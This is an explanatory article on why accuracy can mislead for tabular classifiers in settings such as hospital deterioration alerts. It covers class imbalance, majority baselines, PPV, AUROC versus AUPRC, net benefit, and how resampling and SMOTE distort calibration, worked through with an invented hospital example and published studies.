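# Why high accuracy can mislead in tabular classifiers: class balance, imputation and placeholder encoding in safety-critical decisions

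## Tabular classifiers, their preprocessing and the accuracy figure

A tabular classifier is a model that assigns each row of a table to a class. Each row describes one case, such as a patient, a network connection or a road crash, and each column holds one fact about the case, such as an age, a port number or a speed limit. Often there are only two classes, the outcome of concern and everything else. The model learns how the columns relate to the classes from rows whose class is already known, and its users then apply it to new rows.

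The usual measure of a tabular classifier's performance is accuracy, the share of all test cases that it classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on the model, on which rows are in the test set, and on preprocessing, which includes how the designers filled in missing values, recorded unknown categories and converted words into numbers.

Many hospitals use such models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of the US hospitals answering a 2024 survey used predictive AI together with their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those users, 92% applied it to predict how inpatients would fare, and 82% said they had evaluated their models for accuracy. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such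 tool, a hospital ward alert cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. It uses 97 columns, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, to estimate the chance that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Help may come too late for a patient the alert misses, and a false alarm takes a nurse away from someone else.

In network security, each row is a "flow", which summarizes one exchange between two machines by listing their addresses and ports, the protocol, the number of packets and the duration. The classifier has to separate attacks from ordinary traffic. Butt, Hotho and Schlör (2026) report in *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* that earlier papers in this field used accuracy more than any other measure. In a third case, from road safety, Somvanshi, Hebli and colleagues (2025) trained models on 23,301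 records of electric-vehicle crashes in Texas for *Tabular Data with Class Imbalance*. The models classified each crash as fatal or severe injury, lesser injury, or no injury, and the best reached an accuracy of 96%.

### One row through the pipeline

The example here is an invented hospital whose test data cover 10,000 stays, one row each. In 300 of them the patient deteriorated, meaning they died on the ward or were moved to intensive care. This 3% rate is realistic, since between 3.0% and 3.6% of admissions in the three groups that Churpek and colleagues studied included a transfer from the ward to intensive care. The hospital trained its models on other, earlier stays.

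The table has four columns: age, heart rate, blood lactate and admission source. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Doctors order the test for only some patients, so the value is often missing. Admission source records where the patient came from, and the clerk sometimes enters "Unknown". One patient, for example, is 71 and has a heart rate of 104, no lactate result and an "Unknown" source.

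Many models need a number in every cell. Imputation fills each missing value with a substitute, and median imputation uses the column's median, the middle value when all the recorded ones are in order. If the median lactate among the training stays is 1.6 millimoles per litre, a missing lactate value becomes 1.6. Designers like the median because a few extreme readings or typing errors hardly change it, which is why Somvanshi and colleagues used it for ages, model years and speed limits.

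"Unknown" is a placeholder, a code used where no value exists. In a numeric column, the code might be 0 or -999. Designers often treat a word like "Unknown" as one more category, and many do the same with categorical cells that are empty. In the crash records, Somvanshi and colleagues filled empty cells in the categorical columns with the most common value but left the "Unknown" entries unchanged.

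The words in the table still have to be converted to numbers. One-hot encoding replaces a categorical column with one 0/1 column for each category. If the hospital distinguishes emergency, planned, transfer and unknown admissions, the admission column becomes four columns, which hold 0, 0, 0, 1 for this patient. The patient's two measurements, blank and "Unknown" are now seven numbers: 71, 104, 1.6, 0, 0, 0, 1. In *Enhancing Model Generalizability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Chuang, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 83 columns on 412 dialysis patients and had 113 after encoding.

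Label encoding, the main alternative, keeps one column and gives each category an integer, such as 0 for emergency and 1 for planned. The order of the integers is arbitrary, but models built from decision trees handle that fairly well, and the table stays narrow. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), which predicts diabetes risk from a US national health survey, uses label encoding for both reasons.

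Some designers then resample the training data, which means changing its class balance (the proportions in which the classes occur) by dropping, copying or synthesising rows. Churpek and colleagues dropped uneventful rows until half of those left were cases of deterioration. Somvanshi and colleagues instead added rows using SMOTE, which creates synthetic rows of a rare class between existing ones, and then removed noisy or overlapping rows of the most common class. In the invented hospital, resampling would affect only the earlier stays, not our patient's row.

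Training is the search for a rule that connects the numbers to the known outcomes. In logistic regression, the rule is a weighted sum of the columns, converted to a value between 0 and 1. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110. Gradient boosting, the method behind eCARTv5, adds up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Other options include neural networks and large models already trained on other tables. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several families of models across 3,030 public datasets and found no overall winner.

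Whatever rule the classifier uses, it produces a score. To turn that score into a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the hospital flags a case. If the hospital's Model A gives this patient a score of 0.23, the hospital flags the case at a threshold of 0.20 but not at 0.30.

### How common these steps are

Filling missing values with a single typical value is common practice in medicine. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of 47 studies from intensive care, found that most dropped columns with many missing values (typically more than 20% to 40%) and filled the gaps in the remaining columns with the mean or median.

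Median imputation and one-hot encoding are also used together. In *CT Open* (2026), a benchmark for predicting clinical trial outcomes, the conventional models share a pipeline that does both, except for one model that fills numeric gaps differently. *TabK* (2026) addresses a related problem, estimating how many groups a set of unlabelled rows falls into, and applies both steps to all its datasets as "a standard preprocessing pipeline". Placeholder categories are equally routine. Jiang and colleagues put one in every empty categorical cell of their collection, though they filled numeric gaps with the column's average and used one-hot encoding only for their simplest neural network. *Beyond Binary Classification* combines median imputation with a separate category for missing entries.

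These steps are optional. Some programs, particularly those that build trees, accept empty cells. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, therefore fills numeric gaps only for models that need it, though by default it one-hot encodes columns with more than two categories. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues carried a patient's last reading forward if there was one (a lactate result for no more than 24 hours) and otherwise left the cell empty. Chuang and colleagues used a more elaborate method called missForest, which predicts each missing value from the other columns, as did Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026) in *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*.

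### Testing on rows the model has not seen

A model that had memorised its training rows would classify them all correctly but be useless on new patients. This is called overfitting. The standard precaution, described in *Cross-validation*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, is to hold back some of the data as a test set and measure performance only there.

Dividing the data into only training and test sets is often not enough. Designers have to choose settings, such as the number of trees, and if they keep adjusting them until the test score looks good, they have in effect used the test set to build the model. They therefore choose settings using a third part, the validation set, and keep the test set for the end. Butt and colleagues and Somvanshi and colleagues both divided their data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test rows. Butt and colleagues also stratified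 the division, so each part kept the class balance of the whole.

One patient can appear in the table more than once, so researchers also choose whether to split the data by patient or by record. Cheng and colleagues divided 169,807 patients from two Taiwanese medical centres 8:1:1 by patient, so that no one's data appeared in more than one part. They then tested the models on 54,515 patients from a third hospital. Churpek and colleagues developed eCARTv5 on data from seven hospitals in Illinois and tested it at 21 hospitals in four other states, first on past records and then on 205,946 new admissions as the data came in.

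Small datasets have too few rows to set so many aside, and the result may depend on which rows end up in the test set. Cross-validation eases both problems. In its basic form, the designer splits the training data into k equal parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the one left out. The designer repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then reports the average result. The scikit-learn guide does this with five folds on a table of 150 iris flowers and gets accuracies of 0.96, 1.00, 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00, an average of 0.98. Designers usually choose five or ten folds. Cross-validation takes more computing time because the designer has to train the model k times, and the guide still recommends a separate test set for the final evaluation.

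Preprocessing has to respect the same division. The median that fills a gap and the list of categories that one-hot encoding turns into columns both come from data. The guide recommends learning such things from the training rows and then applying them to the held-out rows, as Chuang and colleagues did in every fold. This is meant to prevent leakage, in which the model or its evaluation receives information that would not be available in real use.

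### The confusion matrix

After testing, each held-out row has a true class and a predicted class. A confusion matrix is a table that counts each combination of the two, which gives four counts when there are two classes. The class of concern is called "positive", so a patient who deteriorates is a positive case. That patient is a true positive (TP) if the model flags them and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A patient who stays well is a false positive (FP) if flagged and a true negative (TN) if not. Four common rates come from these counts.

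| Rate | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all test cases classified correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) |
| Sensitivity | share of positive cases that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | share of negative cases that the model leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged cases that are truly positive | TP / (TP + FP) |

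Machine-learning papers tend to call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". The crash records have three classes, so their confusion matrix has nine cells. Accuracy is the number of cases on the diagonal, where the predicted class matches the true one, divided by the total number of cases.

Sensitivity and PPV measure different things, and one can rise while the other falls. On one set of network traffic, a detector that Butt and colleagues tested caught 87% of the attack flows, and 90% of its alarms were right. Another caught 98%, but only 80% of its alarms were right. Moving the threshold of a single model has a similar effect. eCARTv5 gives scores from 0 to 100, and its test on past records covered about 133 million scores. In that test, a threshold of 93 gave a sensitivity of 51.8% and a PPV of 9.0%. At 97, the sensitivity fell to 38.6% and the PPV rose to 14.2%.

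In the invented hospital, Model A has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. It therefore flags 180 of the 300 patients who deteriorated and misses the other 120. Of the 9,700 who did not deteriorate, it does not flag 9,215 and raises false alarms for the other 485.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated | 180 (true alarms) | 120 (missed patients) | 300 |
| Did not deteriorate | 485 (false alarms) | 9,215 (correct silences) | 9,700 |
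| Total | 665 | 9,335 | 10,000 |

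## How class balance sets the accuracy figure

Model A classified 9,395 of the 10,000 stays correctly, which is an accuracy of 93.95%. Most of these were patients who stayed well, simply because most patients did. Splitting the correct cases by class shows how much the mix matters. The true positives, as a share of all cases, are the prevalence (the share of cases that are positive) times the sensitivity. The true negatives are likewise the share of negative cases times the specificity. Adding them gives

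accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

which for Model A is 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9395.

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning*. The class balance of the test set determines the weights. In the invented hospital, specificity has 32 times the weight of sensitivity. If Model A missed all 300 deteriorating patients but kept its specificity, its accuracy would fall by less than two points, to 92.15%. If it caught all 300, its accuracy would rise to only 95.15%.

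A reader who has all three figures from one test set can also use the formula to recover the prevalence, as (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity), though rounding can ruin the estimate. In one example from Baygin and colleagues, the rounded accuracy of 0.89, sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 fit any prevalence from 0 to 20%.

### The majority baseline

Suppose the hospital replaces Model A with a rule that never raises an alarm. The rule needs no training and no data about the patient. Its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%, so its accuracy is 97%. This figure is the majority baseline, the accuracy obtained by always predicting the most common class.

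The never-alarm rule is useless to the ward, yet its accuracy is 3.05 points higher than that of a model that catches 180 patients. A useless model can therefore have high accuracy and even rank above a useful one. Even if Model A caught every deteriorating patient, its accuracy would stay below 97% unless it also raised fewer false alarms.

Model A is less accurate than the never-alarm rule because it raises more false alarms than true ones. It correctly classifies 180 cases that the rule gets wrong, all true alarms, but its 485 false alarms are cases that the rule gets right. The net loss is 305 cases in 10,000, or 3.05 percentage points. In general, a two-class model is more accurate than a never-alarm baseline only if more than half of its alarms are true, which is a hard standard to meet when the outcome is rare.

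Published accuracy figures can be close to this baseline. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues, 2020) reviews attempts to predict preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterine muscle. In one, Sadi-Ahmed and colleagues used only the 138 recordings made after the 26th week of pregnancy. They detected the contractions in each recording and built columns from them, such as the number of contractions and their average duration. Their model distinguished term from preterm pregnancies with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for always predicting "term" on the same recordings.

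On 138 recordings, that gap amounts to about four more correct answers. A 95% confidence interval for 0.89 on a test set of this size runs from roughly 0.83 to 0.93, which includes the baseline. The accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of errors the model made. If 19 of the recordings were preterm, which fits the baseline, 0.89 could mean that the model found four of them with no false alarms or all 19 with 15 false alarms, and these would be very different tools for an obstetrician. Vandewiele and colleagues counted this among the few studies of the dataset with a sound evaluation, and objected only that the figure makes clinical usefulness hard to judge. They found more serious errors in many of the other preterm-birth studies.

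### The same model at a different prevalence

A nurse who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true, which is the positive predictive value. Bayes' rule gives it as the probability that a case is both positive and flagged, divided by the probability that it is flagged at all. Flagged cases are either true positives, whose share of all cases is prevalence × sensitivity, or false positives, whose share is (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Hence

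PPV = prevalence × sensitivity / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

Model A's PPV is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0485), or 27%. If its developer had tested it on 5,000 patients who deteriorated and 5,000 who did not, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would have raised 3,000 true alarms and 250 false ones, for a PPV of 92%. A hospital that bought the model because of that figure would get nearly three false alarms for every true one.

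| Prevalence | Model A's accuracy | Majority baseline | Model A's PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.65% | 99% | 11% |
| 3% | 93.95% | 97% | 27% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 50% | 92% |

As the outcome becomes rarer, accuracy rises but positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, falls. Baygin and colleagues show this for a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. When they lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900 while PPV fell from 0.889 to 0.008.

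Accuracy rises in these examples because specificity is higher than sensitivity. If the two are equal, accuracy doesn't change with class balance. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases, where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6. Accuracy is 0.6 whether 10 or 5 of the cases are positive, but PPV is 0.6 with 10 positives and 0.33 with 5.

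Accuracies from two test sets with different prevalences are therefore not generally comparable, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. A model with 94% accuracy on one hospital's patients may be better or worse than a model with 90% on another's.

These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity constant, which is reasonable if the illness produces the same signs everywhere and only its frequency differs. But hospitals also differ in how sick their patients are and in how staff take measurements, so sensitivity and specificity may change too. If they do, the formula gives only a first estimate of the PPV at a new site.

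### What other measures add and leave out

Several other measures can distinguish Model A from the never-alarm rule. In this table, T is the total number of cases and t is the decision threshold, expressed as a probability.

| Measure | Definition | Model A | Never-alarm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | 0.775 | 0.5 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.38 | undefined |
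| AUROC | probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one | between 0.57 and 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | area under the plot of PPV against sensitivity at every threshold | requires every patient's score | 0.03 |
| Net benefit at t = 0.10 | TP/T − (FP/T) × t/(1 − t) | 0.0126 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, so prevalence doesn't affect it. This corrects the ranking but hides how many alarms are false, since Model A gets 0.775 whether its PPV is 92% or 11%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, warns for this reason that balanced accuracy can overstate clinical usefulness. Weighting the classes equally also sets a trade-off between missed patients and false alarms. In the invented hospital, one missed patient lowers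 balanced accuracy as much as 32 false alarms do, although nobody on the ward chose that ratio.

The MCC is the correlation between the predicted and true classes, and it ranges from −1 to 1. It uses all four counts, and *SoftMCC* (2026) cites a series of papers that promote it over accuracy and balanced accuracy for imbalanced data. The MCC changes with prevalence, and Model A's would be 0.59 on the 50/50 test set. For the never-alarm rule, the formula is zero divided by zero, which scikit-learn reports as 0. The MCC doesn't show which kind of error the model makes. Swapping Model A's 120 missed patients and 485 false alarms in the formula leaves its MCC at 0.38.

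AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. Computing it requires the individual scores, but the four counts limit its possible values. Among all pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, Model A flagged only the patient who deteriorated in 57% (0.60 × 0.95), so it ranked those pairs correctly. It flagged only the other patient in 2% (0.40 × 0.05). In the remaining 41%, it flagged both patients or neither, so the counts don't determine which patient it ranked higher.

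AUROC does not depend on prevalence or the threshold, so it does not show how many alarms will be false. It also hides poor calibration, because only the order of the scores affects it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though every patient would then appear to be at very low risk.

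The precision-recall curve accounts for false alarms by plotting PPV against sensitivity. Model A's counts give one point on the curve, a PPV of 0.27 at a sensitivity of 0.60. Uninformative scores give an area under the curve (AUPRC) about equal to the prevalence, so the same AUPRC can be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. Baygin and colleagues lowered the prevalence in one set of scores from 50% to 1% by repeating each negative case 99 times. AUROC stayed at 0.866, but average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. AUPRC also leaves out true negatives, the patients the model correctly does not flag.

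### Net benefit

Unlike these measures, net benefit accounts for how bad the hospital considers a missed patient compared with a false alarm. It does this through the decision threshold. If doctors would act on a risk above 10% but not below it, they are indifferent at exactly 10%. At that point, a one-in-ten chance of helping must balance a nine-in-ten chance of a needless intervention, so one needless intervention does a ninth as much harm as one needed intervention does good. For a threshold t, this ratio of harm to good is t/(1 − t).

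Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted at this rate, all divided by the number of cases. If Model A's alarms came from a 10% threshold, its net benefit would be (180 − 485/9) / 10,000, or 0.0126. That is equivalent to catching 126 patients per 10,000 stays with no false alarms. The usual comparisons are with treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody. Treating everybody means flagging all 10,000 stays, which gives (300 − 9,700/9) / 10,000, or −0.078, so Model A has a higher net benefit than either.

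Van Calster and colleagues examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a risk threshold of 10%. Among 894 women, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Its accuracy of 0.79 and AUROC of 0.91 do not show that, at this threshold, it is only slightly better than giving everyone advanced surgery, which requires no model. The model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for advanced surgery for everyone.

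The same case shows that accuracy can fall when a model improves. ADNEX had underestimated the risks, and 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, sensitivity and the number of false positives both rose at the 10% threshold, and accuracy got markedly worse. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "improper" if the correct probabilities do not give the best expected result. By their analysis, accuracy is improper at any threshold except 0.5, and balanced accuracy is improper at any threshold except the prevalence.

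Net benefit also has limitations. It depends on a threshold that doctors may disagree about. For ADNEX, clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, as a decision curve. The maximum net benefit equals the prevalence, so values of 0.0126 in one hospital and 0.44 in another do not show which model is better. A single net benefit figure also does not show that Model A missed 120 patients.

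### AUROC or precision-recall area for rare classes?

Many machine-learning papers state that AUPRC is better than AUROC when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for precision-recall plots, arguing that ROC plots of imbalanced data can mislead because viewers misinterpret high specificity. With 9,700 negative cases, a false-positive rate of 5% looks small on the plot but produces 485 false alarms. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the same reason for calling the precision-recall curve often more informative for skewed data.

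Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied that this confuses a property of the classifier with a property of the dataset. They simulated three classifiers of different skill on 10,000 cases, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same at all three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically. They tried to correct AUPRC for prevalence by subtracting it, dividing by it or rescaling, but none of these worked because the effect of prevalence depends on how good the classifier is.

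In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined a mistake as a positive case ranked immediately below a negative one. They proved that correcting any such mistake by swapping the two cases raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas AUPRC rises more when the pair is nearer the top of the ranking.

Suppose the highest-scoring patient in the invented hospital stayed well and the second-highest deteriorated. Swapping them raises average precision about 2,800 times as much as moving the 181st deteriorating patient from rank 1,001 to rank 1,000. But Model A flags the 665 highest-scoring patients, so the swap at the top changes no decision, and the model misses the 181st deteriorating patient.

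McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUPRC and AUROC should depend on the use. AUPRC suits a search in which only the top candidates matter and false positives are expensive, such as picking molecules for laboratory tests. AUROC suits screening, where missed cases do the most harm and the important mistakes are further down the ranking. It also suits comparing models when no particular use has been chosen.

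They also found a risk of unfairness. In a simulation with two groups of patients, one with 5% prevalence and the other with 1%, selecting models by AUPRC improved results mainly for the higher-prevalence group. In one version, it made the ranking worse for the lower-prevalence group. Their tests on four real datasets gave weaker support. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the effect was clearer where the prevalences differed more.

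Papers often state this belief without a supporting source. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Rarity alone does not determine which mistakes matter, so the general claim for AUPRC fails. The worry about false alarms is still sound, but AUPRC addresses it only indirectly. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because a small false-positive rate can mean many false detections. It also rejects AUPRC, in favor of capping the share of false detections directly. A hospital can do much the same by checking PPV and sensitivity at the threshold it will use, on a sample of patients that matches its own prevalence. AUROC and AUPRC both average over thresholds that the hospital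 would never choose.

### When plain accuracy is adequate

Accuracy weights every error equally, so it is a good guide when all errors do equal harm. If a false alarm did as much harm as a missed patient, the hospital would be right to prefer the never-alarm rule, which makes 300 errors to Model A's 605. Model A becomes the better choice once a missed patient does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm (485/180). Most wards would presumably put the ratio higher.

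The prevalence must also be known and stable. At 3% the never-alarm rule has the higher accuracy, but at 10% Model A does, so a ranking based on one mix of patients may not hold for another. A machine that sorts two kinds of parts arriving in fixed proportions might meet both conditions if either mistake means sorting one part again.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reach the same two conditions by showing that accuracy is a special case of net benefit with equal error costs. They add a third condition, that people agree on the trade-off, and think all three are rarely met together in practice. Researchers rely on accuracy anyway. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences outside healthcare, where more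 than half of the papers used it.

Balanced classes are neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy to be a good guide. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that the problems attributed to imbalance are specific to accuracy as a measure, and that a rare outcome is not a problem in itself. The classes were almost perfectly balanced in the ADNEX data, where 49% of the tumours were malignant, but accuracy was still a poor guide because missing a cancer is far worse than operating too extensively on a benign tumour.

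## Rebalancing the training data

Many designers change the class balance of the training data in the hope that the model will detect more of the rare cases. This doesn't change how many of a hospital's patients deteriorate. Designers should leave the test data alone, because accuracy and PPV both change with its class balance.

Researchers often mistakenly resample the test data along with the training data. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) examined 110 published applications of resampling and found that 46 reported results on resampled test data.

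### Dropping, copying, synthesising and weighting

Suppose the invented hospital trains its model on 20,000 earlier stays, and the patient deteriorated in 600 of them. Random undersampling balances the classes by keeping those 600 and a random 600 of the others, which discards 18,800 stays. Random oversampling keeps every stay and copies randomly chosen cases of deterioration until there are 19,400, or about 32 rows for each real case. A flexible model may then memorise the copied patients.

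SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which dates from 2002, creates new cases instead of exact copies:

1. Take a patient who deteriorated.
2. Find the five most similar patients who also deteriorated, measuring similarity by the straight-line distance between their values.
3. Choose one of these five neighbours at random.
4. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and create a new patient with the values x + u × (neighbour − x), where x stands for the first patient's values.
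5. Label the new patient as deteriorated, and repeat until the classes balance.

For example, the first patient might be 71, with a heart rate of 104 and a lactate of 3.0, and the neighbour 75, with a heart rate of 112 and a lactate of 3.8. If u is 0.25, the synthetic patient is 72, with a heart rate of 106 and a lactate of 3.2. The method assumes that anyone whose values fall between those of two deteriorating patients would also deteriorate. It also needs adapting for 0/1 columns, where a value of 0.25 has no meaning.

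Class weighting leaves the rows unchanged and makes errors on the rare class count for more during training. Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026) used it in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* to predict death within 30 days of heart surgery. Of their 325 patients, 8% died. They gave each class a weight of 1 / (2 × its share of the data), which is 6.25 for a death and 0.54 for a survival, so that both classes had equal total weight. They preferred this to SMOTE because SMOTE adds synthetic patients. For logistic regression, though, giving a row a weight of 32 has the same effect as including it 32 times, so weighting has the same side effects as copying rows.

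### The argument for rebalancing

The usual argument has four steps:

1. A model trained on imbalanced data flags few of the rare cases.
2. It flags few because it has learned too little about how they differ from the rest.
3. Balanced training data would teach it to tell the classes apart better.
4. This gain outweighs any side effects, and no simpler method provides it.

Step 1 is correct at a threshold of 0.5, the usual default. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated data in which 1% of cases were positive, logistic regression trained on the unaltered data had a median sensitivity of 0%.

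Step 2 doesn't follow. If 3% of patients deteriorate, a patient with a 23% risk is in far more danger than most, and a model that outputs 23% may have learned a great deal. The hospital fails to flag this patient only because 23% is below the 50% threshold. That is separate from how well the model can tell the classes apart, which AUROC measures without a threshold.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues checked this using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 658 (20%) of whom had malignant tumours. Their models used the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of small growths called papillary structures. They set aside 674 women for testing and trained two versions of logistic regression on the rest, using the data unaltered, undersampled, oversampled and with SMOTE. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

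At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on unaltered data detected only about 30% of the malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. However, they ranked the tumours as well as the models trained on resampled data did. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, the results were much the same as those from resampling and keeping the threshold at 0.5. Both approaches gave a sensitivity between 69% and 75% and a specificity between 74% and 78%.

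The simulations covered 24 scenarios, with 2,000 training sets for each. The training sets had 2,500 or 5,000 cases, 3 to 24 columns, and positive rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. Resampling did not raise the median AUROC in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered it, which is unsurprising because it can shrink 2,500 rows to about 50.

Having too few rare cases is a problem, but their number matters more than their share of the data. Probabl's course notebook *Imbalanced classification* warns that with fewer than 1,000 of them, designers face the usual difficulties of small datasets, such as unstable estimates and overfitting. In its example, only 2.5% of rows are positive, but a million rows still contain 25,000 positive cases. Rebalancing doesn't fix a shortage, since the invented hospital has 600 real cases of deterioration however many synthetic ones it adds.

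### Tests on other kinds of model

Rebalancing might help flexible methods more than logistic regression, which is a simple one. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), two of whom also co-wrote the ovarian study, tested six methods in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. When 2% of cases were positive, every form of resampling raised AUROC for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for support vector machines, which separate the classes by the widest gap. But every form lowered AUROC for XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program. Step 3 therefore holds for some models, though the effects were often small.

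Results on real patients are less favourable. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Oversampling lowered AUROC by a median of 0.002 and SMOTE by 0.01, while undersampling made no clear difference. For one random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But it worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), from 0.016 to 0.118.

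Elor and Averbuch-Elor report a similar divide in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (2022). Balancing could help weak classifiers but not the strong gradient-boosting programs LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. Even without balancing, the strong programs did better than the weak classifiers did with it. For yes-or-no decisions by the strong programs, adjusting the threshold worked as well as balancing and took less computing.

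Intharah and colleagues' benchmark suggests why SMOTE has such a good reputation. They compared it with no resampling across many datasets and models. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the comparisons on the G-mean (the square root of sensitivity times specificity), which depends on the threshold, but in 49.7% on AUROC and only 34.3% on AUPRC. We would expect this pattern if SMOTE mostly shifts scores past a fixed threshold. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold worked better than SMOTE even on the G-mean.

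Many researchers never make that comparison. Of the 71 experimental studies that Intharah and colleagues reviewed, only three tested a moved decision threshold and only one tested plain class weighting. Of the 69 that proposed a new method, 68 ranked their own method best.

### What happens to the probabilities

A model is well calibrated if, among patients it predicts have a 10% risk, about 10% deteriorate. Rebalancing worsens calibration because the model learns from data in which half the patients deteriorate.

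The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A patient's odds of deteriorating are the odds for patients in general, multiplied by how much more common this patient's measurements are among those who deteriorate than among those who don't. Randomly dropping or copying rows changes the general odds but not the multiplier. The true odds can therefore be recovered with a prior correction:

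true odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [τ / (1 − τ)]

Here π is the prevalence where the hospital uses the model, and τ is the share of positive cases in the training data. If the training data is balanced 50/50, τ / (1 − τ) is 1, so at 3% prevalence the correction multiplies the odds by 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031. A score of 90% is equivalent to odds of 9. The correction reduces these to 0.28, which is a risk of 22%.

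| Score after 50/50 training | Risk at 3% prevalence | Risk at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 3% | 20% |
| 78% | 10% | 47% |
| 90% | 22% | 69% |
| 97% | 50% | 89% |

A score of 50% therefore means average risk. Balancing the data and keeping the threshold at 50% is equivalent to leaving the data alone and lowering the threshold to 3%, which is why the two gave such similar results in the ovarian study. Like balanced accuracy, a 3% threshold treats one missed patient as being as bad as 32 false alarms, and again nobody has asked the ward staff whether they agree. Doctors who want to act on risks above 10% and take the scores at face value will act on patients whose real risk is as low as 0.3%.

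The formula closely matches what van den Goorbergh and colleagues observed. They measured the calibration intercept, which shows how far predicted log-odds are from the truth on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the predictions are too high. The intercept was about 0.06 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The formula gives −1.44 for a move from 19.2% to 50% malignant, which means the model overstates the odds about fourfold. The exaggerated risks would have led to unnecessary surgery. At thresholds of 30% or more, the resampled models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better than using them.

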